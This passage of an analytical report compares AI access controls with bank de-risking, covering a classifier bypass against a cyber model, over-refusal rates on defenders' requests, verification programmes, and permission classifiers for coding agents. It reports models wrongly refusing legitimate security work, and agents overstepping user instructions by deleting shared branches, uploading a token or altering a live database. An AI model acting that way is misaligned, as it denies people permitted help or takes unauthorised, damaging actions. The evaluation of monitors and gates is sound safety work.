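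Another concern was that China could copy the model by training a new one on its answers, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that a few weeks earlier, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic did so. News reports suggested that the company was South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

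The best on-the-record account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, and that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need review by other departments. The government has not published that assessment.

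Anthropic disputes parts of this. A source at the company told Axios that officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't describe the threat. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes officials who say the company dismissed the problem and a source close to Anthropic who denies that the company refused to resolve it. The public record doesn't show who is right, but both sides agree that the government wanted Fable taken down before it sent the letter.

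Officials may therefore have intended to shut the model off for everyone. Export law gave the department power over foreign users, and because Anthropic could not identify them, blocking them meant blocking everyone. If officials had wanted to block only foreigners, a rule based on nationality would have been an odd response to a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could exploit the fault just as well.

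### How serious was the problem?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic gave the same task to less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they could find the same flaws. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

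This is good evidence that the reported flaws gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might have extracted with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any of Mythos's special abilities, though the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is true, an official who feared a catastrophic attack could still defend the department's order under the cost rule, which justifies acting on a very small chance of a very large loss. But a mistaken shutdown would have done the department almost no harm, just as a bank loses little by wrongly blocking a payment.

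### The retrained classifier

Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier before Fable returned. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops others.

In a July post, Anthropic listed debugging, secure coding and fixing known flaws among the tasks the classifier should allow, and said blocks on them were probably false positives. Developers soon reported many. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, Fable wouldn't look for unused lines of code without switching to Opus, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger the switch. Both are common programming terms, and "unsafe" is a keyword in the Rust language, so a filter that reacts to them will stop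 ordinary programmers much as a payment filter stops money sent to Cuba Street. These are individual complaints, though, and Anthropic didn't publish how much the false-positive rate had risen.

Cybersecurity safeguards intervened less often in later models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 fell back to an older model for cybersecurity reasons less often than Fable 5 did. In September, Fable 5.1 cut cyber interventions by about 60%.

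Whether programmers ended up better off than at launch depends on how much interventions rose in July. If the retrained classifier had multiplied them by 2.5, a 60% cut would only have returned them to the launch level. Part of the cut also came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, a kind of task for which Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass in June.

### How far the comparison with de-risking goes

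Barclays and Merchants dropped sound money transfer companies along with risky ones, and Anthropic cut off Americans along with foreigners. None of them had a practical way to separate the customers it could serve from the rest.

The banks made a business decision, even if fear of their regulators influenced it, while Anthropic was obeying an order it had publicly opposed. The banks gave up customers who earned them little. Anthropic lost the use of its newest public model, but it probably kept some of the revenue because customers could still pay for Opus 4.8. There is no published figure for the lost revenue. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%.

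Anthropic seems to have worked hard to restore the service because it had so much at stake. Senior technical staff were in Washington within two days, and Fable was back in less than three weeks. Somali money transfer companies had nobody comparable lobbying for them, because the bank that might have done so was better off without their business.

The banking record predicted that a provider would readmit an excluded group once it could check the group's members cheaply or earn enough from them. Fable came back instead because the department lifted the restrictions. DW reports that it did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Anthropic still had no published way of checking nationality on 1 July, but it no longer needed one. The shutdown therefore supports the idea that providers exclude everyone when they can't tell people apart, but it provides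 little evidence on whether costs and revenue determine when people are readmitted.

It also left the law unclear. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the order, just as none had ruled on Barclays' decision to drop Dahabshiil. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", so the threat of another letter may influence AI companies even if the bureau never sends one.

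### Hong Kong bankers and Chinese-owned companies

Restrictions on Claude have also affected banks. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs removed it from the tools available to its Hong Kong bankers. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* reports that the bank had consulted Anthropic and decided to interpret its contract strictly. JPMorganChase did the same in June because of its licence wording, not the model's performance, according to Stanciuc's *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (2026). Anthropic said it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026).

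Those blocks affected far fewer people than the June shutdown because the banks know which office each employee works in, so they could remove Claude from a menu in Hong Kong and leave it available elsewhere. The decisions look cautious, since staff in Hong Kong had been using Claude under the same supplier's terms, but following a contract that excludes a region isn't necessarily over-compliance.

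Anthropic's own rules are closer to de-risking, because the company chose them and they exclude whole categories. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that its terms already barred use in places such as China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. According to RTÉ, Anthropic therefore extended the ban in September 2025 to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. OFAC applies almost the same test to companies owned by people on its sanctions list, but its rule also covers ownership of exactly 50%.

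Judging each company separately might not address Anthropic's concern. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, so a subsidiary with a clean record could still become a risk later. A Somali money transfer company could at least show a bank how it checked its customers, but a Chinese-owned firm can't change who has legal power over its parent.

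The ownership rule has been hard to enforce. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and says Anthropic stepped up its detection in response. Some of this use seems to have shifted to channels that are harder to monitor, as remittances did when they moved into cash after banks closed accounts.

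## Refused experts and the programmes that verify them

People who defend computer networks or study dangerous diseases have to ask AI models many of the questions an attacker would ask. In a student security contest, models from 2024 refused about one in eight of the defenders' requests, and telling the model that the work was authorised didn't seem to help. Anthropic and OpenAI now run verification programmes that apply a less restrictive gate to users who prove their identity and purpose. The widest access goes to organisations, so a capable student or independent researcher may have no way past the ordinary gate.

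### Refusals in a student security contest

Researchers first measured wrongful refusals with harmless questions that contain alarming words. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes a question about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the test's 250 safe questions.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 2,390 real single-question conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against attacks by professional hackers. All the requests were for legitimate defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests it received, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

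The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off weaknesses in its settings) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none about reading logs. The students therefore got the least help with some of the jobs that matter most during an attack.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of 11 words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained such a word and that they account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals had some other cause. Software trained to predict refusals did little better than chance using only the alarming words and claims of permission, but quite well using a numerical summary of the whole request. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests. A list of safe exceptions might stop a bank's filter from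 flagging Cuba Street, but it would therefore not have prevented many of these refusals.

The count of refusals is rough because a program made it by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help" and "could be used for". It could therefore mistake a full answer with a warning attached for a refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and their results imply that about 35 of the 100 answers the program had flagged were not refusals and that it had missed about five refusals.

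All three models the study tested date from 2024, so its refusal rates are out of date. Companies have since changed what they allow. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities and work through security problems, but writing exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws may still switch them to Opus 4.8. A defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable could easily be switched too.

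### Telling the model that you have permission

Some of the students mentioned the contest or said they were on the "blue team", the defending side. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of the others. The difference could be because people mention permission when they are about to ask for something that sounds bad.

To test this, Campbell and colleagues had the requests rewritten to remove the claims of permission but keep the technical content, and refusals fell to 13.7%. In one example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a "cybersecurity competition try-out". Llama refused, but it answered in full when the rewritten request called the event a "cybersecurity challenge". The rewritten request still gave an innocent purpose, so this example mostly shows how much a refusal can depend on small changes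 in wording.

The numbers are also small. Only about 130 requests mentioned permission, so the rewriting removed about ten refusals. A model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and the paper doesn't report results from resending the original requests unchanged. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate when a request contained both an alarming word and a claim of permission, appears to rest on ten requests. The study gives no sign that stating a lawful purpose helped, but it is less certain that doing so increased refusals.

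### Nationality, education and English

Two other experiments, also on old models, varied who seemed to be asking. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara at MIT added short invented user biographies to ordinary science and general-knowledge questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography. Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users who presented themselves as younger, female or Asian-American.

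So a model can refuse some groups more than others without being instructed to. But these experiments are weak evidence about today's gates, because they tested the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers like Fable's, and because real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography. A better test would send the same borderline questions to a current gate in several languages and from accounts in several countries.

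### Why proof is worth more than a statement

AI companies argue that they can't allow dual-use work on a user's word alone. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar point about cybersecurity, where the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help attackers.

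The argument is sound, and Bayes' theorem shows why. Odds here means the chance that a user is harmful divided by the chance that they are not:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of harmful users who offer it / share of harmless users who offer it)**

Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask advanced virology questions means harm. Anyone can type "I am a vaccine researcher". If harmful and harmless users type it equally often, the chance that someone who types it means harm is still one in 10,000. If harmful users type it twice as often, because they expect to need an excuse, the chance rises to about two in 10,000. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a similar association from jailbreaks that use fake claims of permission.

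Now suppose that 20% of harmless users can pass a check of their identity and workplace, but only 0.2% of harmful ones can. The odds that a user who passes is harmful fall a hundredfold, to about one in a million, so a gate that blocks above one in 100,000 can let these users through. But it still wrongly blocks the other 80% of harmless users, because the risk among users who don't pass is about one in 8,000, slightly higher than before.

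Even a verified biologist can be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and such a scientist would have passed almost any verification check. AI companies therefore have good reason to keep some safeguards and monitoring in place after verification.

### Anthropic's programmes for biologists and security teams

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is open to organisations that do legitimate life sciences research. Verified organisations can use Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for their own research and development, with safeguards that allow more biology work. This access doesn't cover other uses.

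The programme matters more now that the ordinary gate has spread to other models. Anthropic has given Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable's, and they send flagged requests to the older Opus 5. An unverified virologist therefore can't avoid the gate by switching from Fable to the best Opus model.

Fable 5.2's safeguards probably make little difference to most scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. However, an average over many kinds of science can hide a complete block on one.

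Security teams apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, if the safeguards interfere with legitimate defensive work. By November 2026 it covered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Approved teams face fewer cyber restrictions, but some remain. Mythos customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although some security customers who already have an exemption can keep it.

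Anthropic tells refused users where to apply, but its help page doesn't list the required documents, the decision time or the number of successful applicants. The closest figure on the Mythos page is for an earlier scheme, Project Glasswing, which Anthropic extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme for security work in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels of access for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports.

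An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before the identity check, the applicant has to turn on stronger account security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The check uses a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI then decides whether to approve the applicant, considering the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users still have to switch on the looser safeguards.

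Organisations apply through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about their security expertise, the defensive work they have planned and the workspace they will use. Companies can apply for either tier. Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few may get it as an exception.

| Model | Without approval | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
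| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent security researcher who does everything OpenAI asks therefore still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship model. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

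Even with Red, a request may be blocked if it looks high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous, and users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's help pages give no figures for applications or refusals. OpenAI's only statement about waiting times is that the identity check may be quick but access depends on a broader review.

OpenAI has a narrower access route for biology, open to select institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers what they want to do and their biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

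### Who can't get verified

Some exclusions are written into the rules. Anthropic's biology programme and OpenAI's Red tier are open only to organisations. Daybreak is closed to people under 18 and isn't available in every region. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that OpenAI is also restricting access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions. A student from the security contest could apply for Blue, but could get access to Red only if their institution was eligible and applied.

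Money and time are also barriers. A paid plan and a security key are a larger expense for a student in Lagos than for a professional in London. For organisations the main barrier is probably time, and OpenAI warns that incomplete or inaccurate answers can delay an application or cause it to fail. If an application takes 20 hours of work, that is four minutes per researcher at a company with 300 researchers and ten hours per researcher at a laboratory with two.

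Small charities fared worse with banks even where the rules treated everyone alike, which suggests that small organisations will also fare worse in these verification programmes. But the companies' help pages don't break down approvals by applicants' size or country, so it is still a guess that small laboratories or researchers in poorer countries fail these checks more often.

Two reasonable explanations for favouring institutions predict the same rules. One is that an institution can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose, and OpenAI can restrict GPT-6 Cyber to approved internet addresses. The other is that an institution brings in more money for each check. Banks made the same calculation when they left Somali money transfer companies without accounts. OpenAI says a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access, so money can't be the whole explanation.

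Local charities that banks won't serve can receive money through a large charity, but this remedy would be hard to copy for AI access because OpenAI bars approved organisations from sharing or reselling Daybreak access to outsiders. The ban makes sense, since verifying an account holder doesn't verify anyone who borrows the account. An independent researcher would probably have to join an approved organisation rather than just work with one.

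### Appeals and cheaper access

People whom OpenAI turns down have little recourse. They can sometimes retry the identity check, but support staff can't overrule a denial or explain the checks behind it. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue users and apologised for what it called its own error. They had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. British bank customers now have stronger protection when a bank closes their account.

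Users can more easily complain about a particular blocked request. Anthropic has a feedback button, and OpenAI asks approved users to send its support team the error message and a short description of the task. These reports could help the companies improve their gates, but a defender in the middle of an attack needs an answer sooner.

Both companies have tried to make access cheaper. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That could help small water companies or hospitals that would struggle to pay for the tools. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists a year's subscription, free for a standard seat and $15 a month for one with higher limits.

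Another Anthropic scheme gives researchers up to $20,000 in credits, but they must belong to a research institution, and Anthropic doesn't reply individually to applicants it rejects. Credits pay for more questions but don't make the classifier more likely to pass them, so they do little for a toxicologist whose main problem is being refused.

Anthropic says it is also trying to reduce false positives by considering "account trust signals", but doesn't say what they are. If they include a long record of harmless use, they could help people who have no institution to vouch for them, though a new user would have no such record.

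## Permission checks in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task by reading files, running commands and sending data on a user's behalf. People used to review the riskier steps one at a time, and they approved nearly all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model decide whether to allow these steps. In Anthropic's tests, that model wrongly blocked about one in 250 harmless actions and missed about one in six dangerous ones. People missed dangerous commands much more often than the model did when Anthropic showed them one among the routine prompts.

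Claude Fable 5's classifiers are meant to keep dangerous answers from people who might misuse them, but an agent's user is usually innocent and is often the person who gets hurt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists incidents inside the company in which Claude deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Checking the engineers' identities would not have prevented these incidents. A permission gate therefore has to check whether the user authorised the particular action, as a bank does when it phones a customer to confirm a payment.

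There is also less time to catch a mistake, because a deletion takes effect as soon as the command runs, whereas a dangerous answer does no harm until somebody reads it and acts on it.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a user tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's computer and some on a server shared with colleagues. Claude lists them, then proposes a command that would delete a batch from the server. The session is in auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as the usual starting mode for interactive sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then takes these steps in order:

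1. It applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular commands, or to require a prompt for them.
2. It lets through actions that only read files, and most edits to files inside the project.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt instead.
4. If the classifier blocks the command, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

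The deletion goes to the classifier, which first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to lean towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if that verdict is to block. It reads the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of web pages, because these might mislead it.

The classifier should block the command here because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Claude can then delete the local branches or ask the user which ones they meant. If the user had named the branches on the server, the classifier should have let the command run.

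### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

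The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would avoid roughly 800 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it missed. At ten seconds per block, that would save a little over two hours, and recovering from the loss of a live database could easily take longer. But the first stage alone would block about 17 harmless actions in a task of 200, so users would probably turn it off.

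At the same assumed base rate, about one in six of the full gate's blocks would be correct. The invented bank did far worse, with one true alert in 5,000, mainly because its base rate was a thousand times lower.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Sometimes it counted approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Four of PayPal's reviewers made much the same mistake with their colleagues' earlier decisions.

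These results date from March, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that changes made after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, cut the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. It doesn't give a new false positive rate, so we can't tell whether the changes also led to more wrongful blocks.

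### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit project files but can't reach the internet. Only actions that need to leave the sandbox require approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent now gives that approval.

In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

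Codex's reviewer has more information than Anthropic's classifier because it can also read the output of earlier commands, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex stops after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that action for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's 17% came from real cases, so the two figures don't show which gate is better.

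Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If people approve commands out of habit, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials rather than false positives.

### Two independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and checked 253 actions that changed something. Claude Code's auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier is designed not to review. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

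Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they chose unusually hard cases. But Anthropic also says its classifier goes wrong most often on vague requests. A false positive rate of 0.4% on mostly routine work is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier handles unclear instructions.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so their results reflect its design more than the product Anthropic sells. With auto mode, 14.8% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. Auto mode also lowered the share of tasks finished safely, to 44.0% from 57.4%, though the software around the agent differed between the two runs, which may account for some of both changes.

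Their second test shows why reading a command may not be enough to judge whether it is safe. The command "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because each project defines what the command does. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command.

| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
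|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The researchers' approver, reading the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same approver, also shown the effects of a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Stricter checks of the conversation prevented harm mostly by blocking safe commands too. Checking what a command did in a trial run reduced both missed harms and wrongly blocked commands, much as comparing birth dates would have done for TransUnion. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. It works only when the computer can undo the command's effects, and it can't undo sending an email. Wu and colleagues designed the system that performed best, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

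### Two hundred checks in a row

A low false positive rate can still interrupt many long tasks. If each harmless action has a probability *f* of a wrongful block, and the checks are independent, then over *n* actions:

**chance of at least one wrongful block = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If a gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, which is Anthropic's figure, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a task with 200 harmless actions is about 55% (1 − 0.996^200). The chance is 18% for 50 actions and 98% for 1,000. To lower the chance to 5% for 200 actions, the gate would have to wrongly block only about one harmless action in 3,900.

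Real checks aren't independent. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested a gate that applies 23 rules to every action. With one-sentence rules, a leading model raised a false alarm on 2.49% of individual rule checks. If the checks were independent, 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one rule, but only 30.6% did. Adding examples to the rules cut the false alarm rate per check to 0.83%. At that rate, independent checks would flag 17% of harmless actions, but the gate flagged 4.8%.

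The checks therefore seem to have raised false alarms on the same actions, though part of the gap may exist because the rate per check also covers actions that were dangerous in some other way. Beno works for a company that sells such a gate, and the actions were synthetic.

Errors can also cluster within a task. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks writing to a team's cloud storage until someone lists it as trusted, so an agent that needs that storage could be blocked repeatedly. Suppose 100 tasks of 200 actions each produce 80 wrongful blocks in total. If the blocks were spread at random, they would affect about 55 tasks. If they came in groups of eight, they would affect only ten tasks, but the users in those ten would have a much worse time, like bank customers whose common names repeatedly trigger the filter.

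Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, had included at least one denial, right or wrong, since mid-May. At 0.4% per action, the formula gives 10% for sessions of only 26 actions. Gusto's sessions may have been short, its denials may have clustered, or the classifier may have improved. Anthropic doesn't give session lengths, so we can't tell which.

A wrongful block also does less harm here than with instant payments, because the agent can try again. Anthropic says the agent usually needs only a single retry. In OpenAI's snapshot, three of seven denials ended with a question to the user. If the same share applied to Anthropic's wrongful blocks, the chance of needlessly interrupting the user during 200 actions would fall from 55% to 29%. But retries also give an agent pursuing a dangerous action more chances to get it past the gate, which is a good reason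 to stop the agent after repeated denials.

### Do people read the prompts?

Based on the banking record, we would expect reviewers who see mostly false alerts to start clearing them routinely. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. These rates don't test the prediction, because if 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them, while someone who never looked would approve 100%.

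Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they don't approve everything. However, people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

A company could separate inattention from good judgement by having experts grade a random sample of the prompts that users approved. It could also insert known dangerous commands, as in the test proposed for bank reviewers. Anthropic ran a similar test in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them.

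The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the prediction and resembles how people in laboratory searches miss rare objects. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random points in the session. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

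Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, which is harder to explain by habit, though they may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. They also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own projects might do better.

Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little in this study, because the testers caught only six of the 116 unsafe commands it missed. But Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, and a gate that blocked everything would have caught every unsafe command.

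Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

By June, many users were already avoiding the prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. HSBC did much the same when it lowered a country's risk rating to clear alerts.

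Both companies now show users far fewer permission prompts, which is the remedy the banking record suggested. Neither reports whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this review protects them only if they pay more attention than the testers did.

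## Human review of flagged ChatGPT accounts

In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed a British Columbia teenager's violent conversations with ChatGPT. They banned her account and considered telling the police, but decided not to. In February 2026, she killed eight people. OpenAI now uses looser criteria for reporting users, and it made more than 200 reports to police between July and September 2026. It hasn't published how many were justified.

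OpenAI's reviewers noticed a danger, but what they had seen did not meet their rule for calling the police. In Anthropic's coding study, most of the paid testers did not notice the danger they were shown.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews flagged accounts. Classifiers and other automated tools scan what users write and do. When these tools flag an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If OpenAI bans the user, it also tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

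Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

To justify a ban, a reviewer needs to find a broken rule, which is usually visible in the text. To decide whether to report the user to the police, the reviewer has to predict from the same text what the user will do offline. This is harder because people also write about violence in fiction, history and politics, or because they are angry or frightened.

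OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described an earlier version of this process in August 2025, two months after the company banned the teenager's account. It said a small team could refer "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police. OpenAI was not reporting people who seemed likely to harm only themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

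### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

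The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that the suspect had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days the previous June. OpenAI then confirmed that it had banned her account that month and that staff had considered a referral (CP24, 2026). Some reports put the gap between the ban and the attack at over seven months and others at eight, and either could be right because OpenAI has given only the month of the ban. Canadian police confirmed that the company contacted them only after the shootings.

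The extent of the disagreement among staff is less certain. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that sues OpenAI, summarises the Journal's account that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government confirms the review and its outcome but doesn't mention a disagreement.

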